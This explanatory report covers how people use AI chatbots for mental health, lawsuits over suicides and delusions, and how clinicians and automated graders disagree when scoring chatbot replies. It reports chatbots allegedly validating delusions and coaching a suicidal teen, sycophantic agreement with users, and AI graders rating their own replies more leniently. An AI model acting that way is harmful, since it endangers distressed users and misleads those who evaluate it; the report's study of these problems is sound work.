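# Why experts disagree about the design of AI mental-health tools, and how developers use expert advice

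## How do people use AI for mental health, and what must its designers decide?

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Chatbots have been linked with mental health almost from the start. ELIZA, released in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in what a person typed and returning scripted lines. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn the patterns of language from huge collections of text and compose a new reply each time. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, points out that this flexibility leaves developers with less control than they had over the older programs, whose answers they wrote in advance.

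People in distress now turn to two kinds of AI product. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are built for any task, but people also use them for emotional support. Developers design and offer purpose-built tools specifically for mental-health support or treatment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described both kinds in a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight*. According to GAO, purpose-built tools may teach users about mental health, lead them through breathing or therapeutic exercises, or support them between visits to a therapist. Developers say they train these tools on mental-health data and therapeutic techniques. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika fall between the two kinds, because their makers design them for a continuing personal relationship, which some users treat as support.

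US regulation of a chatbot depends on what its maker says it is for. Federal regulators oversee a chatbot only if its maker offers it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so they do not oversee general-purpose chatbots. A purpose-built tool marketed as a treatment for an illness needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised no chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) cautions that the designation does not guarantee authorisation.

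### How many people use them

About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in the Virginia legislative staff's *Supplementary Report* (2026) on chatbots. Estimates of how many people use them for mental health vary much more, mostly because researchers ask about different things.

The firmest figures are for young people. In November 2025, RAND, a non-profit research organisation, asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. 19.2% said yes, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026). Most of those users had never told anyone about it, according to Goulding's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). An earlier study by RAND, Brown and Harvard put the share at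 about one in eight, with use most common at ages 18 to 21, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). Use has probably grown, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

Estimates of use are higher when the question is broader. The psychiatrist John Torous said at a January 2026 panel that one person in three had used a chatbot for emotional support, broadly defined (National Academy of Medicine, *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*). Wei (2025), testifying before a US House subcommittee, cited surveys that put use for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%, and noted that companies report lower figures. *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, gives a figure of three in four teenagers, but for "companionship", of which emotional support is only a part.

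These figures provide little information about purpose-built tools. The RAND survey of November 2025 did not record which kind of chatbot a person had used, so its 19.2% includes users of both purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots. Developers therefore cannot use the figure to show demand for a purpose-built tool or to estimate how many users of their own general-purpose chatbot are seeking help.

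To explain why people turn to chatbots for mental health support, the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) points to loneliness, a shortage of clinicians (worst in rural and poor areas) and an insurance system that gives clinicians little reason to accept insured patients. Chatbots also cost little and are easy to reach.

### How many users are in serious trouble

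Surveys like these do not separate a bad week from an emergency. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to estimate how common emergencies are from users' conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates. The first covers psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with fixed false beliefs) and mania (an abnormally elevated and driven state) together, and the second covers suicide. The third covers what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, which is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being.

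| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people and 0.15% is 150,000. The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

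OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. The main difficulty is that the signs are so rare that even a small error rate can distort the count, a problem the company compares to screening for a rare disease. If 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else will flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Counting the flags would then give a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true 0.07%. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more who show signs. The estimates also count signs in text rather than diagnoses, and they do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

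### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

GAO notes that some developers added safeguards after reports linked general-purpose chatbots to self-harm. The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. Character.AI had faced a similar suit since autumn 2024. The judge in that case let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

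OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The company said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) also said the parents' complaint quoted his chats selectively.

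Other suits concern delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, and a court has allowed the case to continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents two plaintiffs who sued in October 2026, says that months of conversation with ChatGPT brought on psychosis in both, and that they are now recovering. It also represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide.

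In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve such cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among them, involving people aged 16 to 48. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on a single day in October. Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), write that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. Oregon sued in November, seeking at least $2 billion (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). As of 1 December 2026, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing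 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

A complaint gives only one side's account, and even a proven case would not show how common such harm is. Torous told the January panel that researchers have no agreed list of the harms chatbots cause and no way to measure them. The Congressional Research Service says much of what is known comes from short-term studies or from the companies.

### The decisions a designer cannot avoid

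Any chatbot open to the public will receive messages from people in distress and will answer them in some way. Its developer therefore settles a handful of questions about how it responds, whether or not anyone at the company has discussed them.

One decision is whether a chatbot should keep talking with a distressed person or make a crisis referral, which means directing the person to a hotline, an emergency service, a clinician or someone they trust. The January panel wanted referral at any signal of distress, and thought ChatGPT and Gemini already did it well. A later paper, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer. Referring everyone also has a drawback, because a person who only wanted to talk about a break-up may feel dismissed if given a hotline number.

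A user may also say something that is probably false, and the chatbot must then challenge the belief, go along with it or respond without doing either. General-purpose chatbots tend to agree with users, which is known as sycophancy, and GAO notes that no single setting turns this off. In OpenAI's published example of the behaviour it wants instead, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do that, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. Most cases are harder, such as when a user says his mother is spying on him and the chatbot cannot check whether she is.

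Designers must also decide how warm the tool should be. A friendly, affirming manner keeps people talking and may comfort someone who is lonely. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the panel that such validation "feels very good" but is not therapy, and the panel worried that simulated relationships could displace real ones. The attorneys general go further and treat flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

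Perhaps the least comfortable question for designers is whom a chatbot should alert, if anyone, when a user confides suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT about hers but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. A human confidant might have called somebody. A chatbot that did the same would need to know who the user is and whom to call, and it would sometimes be wrong. It might also lose users who confide in it because it tells no one, and the RAND finding about secrecy suggests there are many such people.

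Finally, a company has to make some claim about its tool's benefits, even if only through the wording on its website. Experts whom GAO consulted caution that mentioning "therapeutic approaches" can lead users to expect care comparable to a professional's. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for family doctors, Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its quality.

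### Ratings, trials and what they measure

Developers take these questions to clinicians, whose answers shape the product mainly through ratings. In training, experts write example replies or score a chatbot's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In testing, the developer gives the model a fixed set of difficult conversations. A clinician, or an automated grader (another AI model standing in for a clinician), then scores the replies against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Either way, the score depends on expert judgement, and experts often disagree about the same reply.

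A randomised trial tests whether using the tool changes anything for the user. Researchers randomly assign people to the tool or to a comparison condition, such as a waiting list, a page of information or a human therapist. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences, so the tool probably caused any later difference between them. The choice of comparison matters a great deal. If anxiety falls by five points among people using a chatbot and by four among people on a waiting list, only one point of the improvement can be attributed to the chatbot. The same chatbot might do worse than a good therapist. Some companies report trials of their purpose-built tools, though experts told GAO that the field needs more high-quality studies.

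Ratings produce response measures, which score what the chatbot says. Outcome measures, which trials can provide, record what happens to the user, including symptoms, self-harm and whether the person sought care. A chatbot can score well on response measures even when the outcome is bad. If OpenAI's count in the Raine case is right, ChatGPT referred the boy to help more than 100 times before he died, so a rubric that checked only for referrals would have scored those conversations highly.

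Companies still rely on response measures because a developer can score thousands of replies before releasing a model, with no risk to a patient. Outcomes take months to follow, and suicide is rare enough that a trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect a difference. OpenAI used a response measure when it announced in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The measure counts replies that fall short of the company's own written standard, and reducing them may or may not reduce harm to people.

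## How much do clinicians disagree about an AI's reply, and why?

A clinician's score for a chatbot's reply is useful only if another qualified clinician would have given roughly the same one. Inter-rater reliability measures how consistently different experts score the same items, after allowing for chance agreement or for how much the items really differ. It is often low for replies to people in distress, but some teams have raised it, mainly by asking clinicians narrower questions.

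### Why 74% agreement can mean very little

In one of the few figures a company has published, OpenAI reported when announcing its October 2025 update that clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. With only two possible verdicts, people often agree by chance, since two people who each decided by tossing a coin would agree half the time.

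Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of replies and each faults half of them. By chance they would both fault 25% and both approve 25%, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.24 ÷ 0.50, or 0.48. Now suppose they still agree on 74% of replies, but each faults only a fifth. By chance they would both fault 4% and both approve 64%, so chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.32, or 0.19.

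| Raw agreement | Kappa if each clinician faults half the replies | Kappa if each faults a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

OpenAI called its clinicians' reliability "fair" but did not say which statistic it used or what share of replies the clinicians faulted, so outsiders cannot tell which column applies.

In many studies, clinicians score each reply from 1 to 5 instead of giving a verdict. Researchers then usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from some clinicians being stricter than others and from disagreements about particular replies. Another common statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the actual disagreement with what researchers would expect if they shuffled all the scores at random. Like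 kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied this disagreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. They invented 90 messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and eating disorders. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the person spoke. One drinker hints that his after-work routine has become "elaborate", while another says outright that he is drinking far more. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered the 90 messages, giving 360 replies.

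Three psychiatrists scored every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Psychiatrist A treats children and adolescents and had four years of experience, B treats adults and had thirteen, and C treats both and had eight. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric, scoring practice replies and discussing where they differed. Then they scored the replies alone, without knowing which model wrote each one.

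| Factor | ICC for a single psychiatrist | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
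| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues classify reliability below 0.40 as poor, and all eight figures fall below that. For all factors together, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between replies.

Averaging the scores of more psychiatrists can make the result more stable. The mean of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.525. If additional psychiatrists differed in the same way, a panel of nine would have a reliability above 0.75, which counts as excellent. The boundaries factor would need a panel of 32 to reach that level. A stable average can still be a poor guide, however. If half of a large panel gives a reply 4 and half gives it 2, the average will reliably be 3, and a developer who trains towards it is following a standard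 that nobody on the panel holds. Jafari and colleagues oppose simple averaging for this reason and suggest labelling each score with the outlook of the expert who gave it.

They identified those outlooks by interviewing each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the scoring. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed replies that avoided harm, even if they did little good. B cared most about engagement, meaning whether the person would go on to seek help. B thought a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. C stressed culture and stage of life, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

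### The dispute over boundaries

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, a rating of how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and advises professional help. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and Psychiatrist C gave 163 of those replies (96%) a 2.

C gave a 2 to 92% of all 360 replies, so C would have given a 2 to about 92% of A's 4s even if their scores had been unrelated. The pattern therefore doesn't show that C contradicted A reply by reply. C applied one rule to almost every reply, giving a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised at how few did. A was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

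Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which means agreement was worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a consistent difference in strictness could also make alpha negative. If two psychiatrists gave every reply a 4 and the third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two of them had ranked the replies in opposite orders. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, which suggests that the three psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together a little.

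Developers can work around a difference in strictness by asking clinicians which of two replies is better, since a strict rater and a lenient one may choose the same reply. That would not have helped much here, because C's scores show no preference between two replies that both received a 2.

The wording of the rubric probably widened the gap. A 2 covers replies that have no disclaimer or that overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that refers the user to a doctor but doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI fits neither description, so C could defend a 2 and A could defend a 4. If the researchers had asked about disclaimers and referrals separately, the two psychiatrists could have agreed about what the reply contained. They would still have disagreed about whether users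 need the disclaimer, which practice with a rubric can't resolve.

### Weaknesses of the study

The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States and chosen for their different specialties and outlooks, so it cannot show how often psychiatrists in general disagree. Jafari and colleagues therefore call their result an existence proof, meaning that disagreement this large can occur under careful conditions.

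The evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed is stronger than the evidence that their outlooks explain why. With one psychiatrist per outlook, nobody can separate the effect of C's beliefs about culture from C's personal strictness. The interviews took place after the scoring, and the researchers analysed them to explain gaps they had already found. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency that would also appear if one psychiatrist scored the same replies twice. A stronger test would be to ask many clinicians to state their outlook before scoring, then check whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other.

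The researchers also misread their own harm scores. In the results, they treat a high score as a sign of greater harm and conclude that C saw the replies as more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. But 5 is the best score in both their methods section and the full rubric in the appendix, and a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. The psychiatrists saw those descriptions on screen as they worked. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 therefore mean that, of the three psychiatrists, C found the replies safest, but also least warm and least open about their limits. B, who worried that people might give up on seeking help, saw the most harm. The mistake does not affect the reliability figures, but it weakens the description of C as uniformly alarmed.

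Replies about suicide and psychosis both divided the psychiatrists somewhat more than replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) did, by roughly a seventh of a point. On average, a psychiatrist's score lay 0.602 points from the mean of the three for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, 0.564 for delusions and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. According to the abstract, replies about suicide and self-harm were the most divisive, but in the detailed results disagreement was higher for hallucinations, by a negligible margin. Extreme disputes did cluster around self-injury, which, together with suicide, accounted for seven of the ten most contested replies.

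Reliability can also be low because the replies are too similar. The ICC compares differences between replies with differences between raters. If nearly every reply deserves a 4 or a 5, even small differences in how strictly raters score outweigh the differences in quality. This probably affected the harm factors, where the averages ranged from 3.9 to 4.8. The psychiatrists were typically only about half a point from their shared mean, but their scores were a poor guide to which reply was better.

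In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated 288 answers to questions about patients' glucose readings, half written by a chatbot and half by clinicians. The ICC for overall quality was 0.272, almost the same as in the psychiatrists' study, so low agreement is not unique to mental health. The ICC fell to 0.154 for the chatbot's answers alone and 0.045 for the clinicians' alone, as one would expect without the contrast between the two sources. The researchers called 0.272 "fair", while Jafari and colleagues called 0.269 poor, so OpenAI's use of "fair" is hard to interpret.

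Similar replies cannot be the whole explanation, though, because doctors also disagreed in a study that deliberately gave them replies of very different quality. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with SIM-VAIL, which uses simulated users, AI models that play people in distress, so that no patient is at risk. The researchers selected 375 exchanges that an automated grader had spread across ten levels of concern, from safe to clearly harmful, and asked 27 doctors to rate the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. On the 104 exchanges that at least two doctors rated, the ICC was still only 0.31.

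These doctors were less specialised than Jafari's psychiatrists. None identified themselves as a psychiatrist, though 17 gave no specialty. They prepared with an instruction sheet that included worked examples. Because the two studies have different weaknesses but reach similar figures, clinicians probably do agree poorly when they score replies on broad scales with little shared training.

### How one company got its clinicians to agree

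Spring Health, a mental-health company, has measured agreement before and after it revised a rubric. In VERA-MH, its test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, simulated users talk to a chatbot over many turns. Clinicians or an automated grader then rate the whole conversation on five questions, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help.

Agreement was poor in the early results from *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations. Pairs of clinicians chose the same rating 43% of the time overall, 48% on whether the chatbot had detected risk and 36% on whether it had acted appropriately. The clinicians rated 46% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice and 7% as actively damaging. Depending on how the remaining ratings were divided, chance alone would have produced the same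 rating roughly 33% to 44% of the time, so the clinicians may have agreed hardly more often than that. Belli and colleagues blamed the disagreement on limited training and unclear rating options.

Clinicians agreed much more in the later validation. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three of six clinicians rate each of 90 new conversations and reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Two clinicians' ratings differed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, so 83% matched exactly. Chance alone would have produced about 28% exact matches, given how often the clinicians used each rating.

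The 43% and 83% figures are the right ones to compare because both measure how often pairs of clinicians chose the same one of four ratings. (The early version had five ratings, but the researchers merged two.) The company did not publish an alpha for the early version, so there is no earlier value to compare with 0.77. The 0.77 can reasonably be compared with the psychiatrists' overall alpha of 0.147. The tasks were very different, but the choice of statistic does not explain a gap that large.

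Too much changed between the two versions to credit any one improvement:

| | Early version (2025) | Later validation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6, all team leads at Spring Health |
| Preparation | Limited training | Training, practice and feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Form | Choose a rating for each question | Answer 30 specific items that determine the ratings |
| Ratings | Included "missed opportunity" and "actively damaging" | Sorted by potential for harm |
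| Exact matches | 43% | 83% |

The feedback is unlikely to explain the agreement, because alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30 conversations, before the clinicians had received any, and it fell slightly afterwards. The training and the new form are more likely causes. Shared habits may also have helped, since all six clinicians worked for the company that built the test. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated agreement, and they do not know whether outside clinicians would agree as closely.

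The questions on the 30-item form are also easier to answer. One is whether the chatbot asked clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts, which a careful reader can check in the conversation. Spring Health had already made the difficult judgements when it wrote the rubric. For example, psychiatrists A and C disagreed about how serious it is when a chatbot fails to mention that it is an AI, and the later VERA-MH rubric classes that failure as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A clinician with C's views could apply that rule accurately while thinking it wrong, so high agreement among raters is no evidence that the rubric is right.

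Even so, the most common disagreement, 63 of the 229, was between one clinician who saw best practice and another who saw high potential for harm. The form makes such wide gaps likely because a single answer can move a rating from the top category to the bottom.

Other teams have reported high agreement, but their results don't settle the question. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental-health professionals to rate answers to real questions from an online counselling forum. Five professionals scored each answer, and alpha ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy. This is the best evidence that a varied group can agree on broad scales, because the professionals held 32 kinds of licence and degree. But Li and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each question, with only four answers to compare, and then averaged the results. The answers also differed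 greatly in quality, with Llama 3.3 averaging 4.29 out of 5 overall and the forum's human therapists averaging 2.60. The researchers did not report an alpha for the item closest to the disputed boundaries factor, which was whether an answer gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure, with three clinicians agreeing 96% of the time on whether replies were adequate. This figure is less informative because the replies averaged 4.69 out of 5 after an AI system had revised them, so almost all were adequate. If two clinicians each approve 95% of replies, they will agree on about 90% by chance. The paper also reports "100% majority agreement", which is guaranteed when three people choose between two options.

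### When an automated grader replaces the clinician

Developers use automated graders because they want to test far more replies than clinicians can read. A grader is usually judged by how well it agrees with clinicians, so disagreements among clinicians limit what the comparison can prove.

In the early VERA-MH work, the grader was much too lenient. It rated 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, while clinicians rated 46% that way, and it never used the "actively damaging" rating. The later version agreed with the clinicians' majority view at an alpha of 0.81. But it still made errors where they matter most, missing 15% to 23% of the cases in which most clinicians saw high potential for harm, depending on the model that did the grading.

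Other studies of AI graders have found mixed results. In SIM-VAIL, the grader's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between two doctors' scores (0.41). Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the grader is at least as reliable as another doctor, though on this evidence individual doctors are not very reliable. Li and colleagues tried nine AI models as graders. The models mostly gave higher scores than the professionals did, and all of them gave the lowest possible toxicity rating even to answers that professionals had flagged. The graders in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

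AI graders also make some errors that humans don't. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models grade conversations, each model rated its own replies as less concerning than the other graders did. Bentley and colleagues advise developers to combine several graders and not to let a model grade itself. But graders that match a panel's ratings perfectly will also reproduce the panel's outlook. Spring Health's grader, for example, applies the company's view of disclaimers to every conversation it grades.

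### Why clinicians disagree

Some disagreement is normal in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues point to trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, and to a review that found clinicians' predictions of suicide risk barely better than chance. Those clinicians had met the patient, whereas someone rating a chatbot's reply has only a few lines of text and has to imagine the rest. Psychiatrist B described having to picture who was receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Developers can reduce this kind of disagreement by telling raters more about the user.

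Clinicians' effort and experience also affect their judgments. In CounselBench, the professionals who spent the most time on the task flagged more sentences as medical advice, and professionals with different lengths of experience scored empathy and accuracy differently.

The remaining causes are differences of belief about treatment and about AI. There is less evidence for these, and it comes mainly from the interviews with the three psychiatrists and the choices researchers made when designing their rubrics.

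#### Technique or relationship

Therapists have long disputed whether patients improve because of particular techniques, such as learning to question a fearful thought, or because of their relationship with the therapist. Psychiatrist B leaned towards the relationship, saying that empathy, along with practical next steps, determines whether someone seeks help. Li and colleagues score empathy because it is linked to the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between therapist and patient, which they call a key predictor of good outcomes. Rahman and colleagues also favoured empathy, giving it a weight of 0.25 and guidance only 0.10, on therapists' advice, in the formula they used to train their grader.

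Weilnhammer and colleagues focus more on how a reply affects the illness. They argue that warmth can make a person worse when it feeds the process that keeps symptoms going. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask whether the door is locked. Each kind, reassuring answer brings relief but strengthens the urge to ask again. A clinician who thinks this way will mark down a reply that B might praise.

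Clinicians who value therapeutic techniques still disagree about whether a chatbot should suggest them. The professionals in CounselBench flagged suggestions of cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness as unauthorised advice, because someone trained must adapt them to the patient. Bentley and colleagues count evidence-based coping strategies as best practice, so a reply that suggests a mindfulness exercise could lose marks under CounselBench's rubric but gain them under theirs. By CounselBench's standard, GPT-5 erred on 85% of the questions that professionals had written to draw out such suggestions. The same standard would also fault a tool built to lead users through therapeutic exercises.

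#### A therapist or no care at all

Clinicians can judge the same reply differently depending on whether they compare it with a good therapist's help or with no help at all. Psychiatrist A judged replies by what an AI can reasonably achieve in one message, and thought it hard to demand an "insanely high standard" of chatbots when psychiatrists, by A's figure, predict suicide risk with only 54% accuracy. Jafari and colleagues note that people wait an estimated 11 years on average between their first symptoms and treatment, so many users could not realistically see a therapist instead.

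Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that a chatbot must avoid systematically repeating conversational patterns that clinicians already know to be harmful. They reject comparing it with whatever help happens to be available. Doing no worse than an untrained person is not enough, they write, because a chatbot reaches huge numbers of people, can be used at any hour and often seems authoritative.

In CounselBench, the chatbots outscored human therapists on overall quality, but those therapists were writing informal posts on a public forum. The result supports a claim that chatbots can beat some of the free advice people find online, though it provides little evidence about how they compare with a course of therapy. Choosing the right comparison is also hard because, as Psychiatrist C pointed out, raters do not know how isolated users are or whom else they could consult. A developer could at least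 ask its users, which would help settle part of this dispute.

#### How much weight to give rare but severe harm

Almost all clinicians want chatbots to harm nobody, but they disagree about how much ordinary helpfulness to give up to prevent a rare disaster. Psychiatrist A put avoiding direct harm ahead of everything else. The VERA-MH rubric is similar, because it rates a chatbot on each question by the worst thing it does, however well it behaves otherwise.

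Rahman and colleagues use a weighted average instead. Safety has a weight of 0.20, so a reply that scored 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would receive 4.2 out of 5. A developer who relied on the average alone would give this dangerous reply a high mark, but Rahman and colleagues' system also tries to repair any factor that scores below 5.

B objects that caution also harms people. Someone who stops looking for help after a cold, defensive answer doesn't appear in any record of dangerous replies. Jafari and colleagues think the two approaches harm different people. Breaking off a conversation to redirect the user may do most harm to people with little access to professional care, while failing to redirect may do most harm to people in an acute crisis. How to weigh one group's interests against the other's is a moral question, and clinical training gives clinicians no special authority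 to answer it.

Raters would at least need to judge the severity of a harm separately from its likelihood. The three psychiatrists' scores for the two correlated at 0.91, which suggests that they based both on one overall impression of risk.

#### What an AI should be allowed to do

The disagreement over boundaries was largely about what role the chatbot should have. C reasoned that a chatbot cannot know who its user is or what help they have, so it must say plainly that it is not a professional. A thought that a reply directing people to professional help already makes the chatbot's role clear enough. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the psychiatrists' views on whether anyone should use AI for mental health at all influenced their scores.

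OpenAI believes ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space" for people to work through their feelings, and can guide them to friends, family or a professional when appropriate. Spring Health's rubric allows a chatbot to hold a supportive conversation but treats encouraging people to rely on AI instead of human help as potentially very harmful. The professionals in CounselBench would leave diagnosis, medication and therapy techniques to licensed people.

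A clinician who thinks a chatbot should only point people towards care will mark it down for giving help that a colleague would reward. More experts and longer training sessions will not remove that difference. If a developer does not tell its raters what the chatbot is for, each rater has to decide, and the scores will combine ratings based on different ideas of its purpose.

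## What should a chatbot do when a user may be suicidal or psychotic?

Developers have to decide what a chatbot should do in an emergency, including whether to refer the user for help immediately or keep talking, whether to contradict a delusion, and whether to alert anyone else. Clinicians have studied these problems for decades, but mostly in conversations between people.

### Refer immediately or keep talking

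The most cautious design responds to the first sign of suicidal thoughts with a hotline number and little else. The January 2026 panel at the National Academy of Medicine wanted a referral at any signal of distress, and California's companion-chatbot law requires operators to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. The alternative is to stay in the conversation, ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, and help them plan how to get through the next few hours. People who favour this approach share Psychiatrist B's worry about cold replies.

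Clinicians who write standards for chatbots often want them to both direct the person to help and keep talking with them. *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists five behaviours that four licensed professionals considered the minimum when replying to someone at high risk. The chatbot should name the danger, show concern, encourage the person to seek help, give a specific resource such as a hotline, and invite them to keep talking. Most of the six models tested showed empathy, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Those models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, are now old. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that newer ones respond much better to obvious crises.

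Asking about suicide does not appear to plant the idea, though many people fear it could. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould and colleagues (2005) gave more than 2,000 New York high-school students a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Students who were asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than those who were not.

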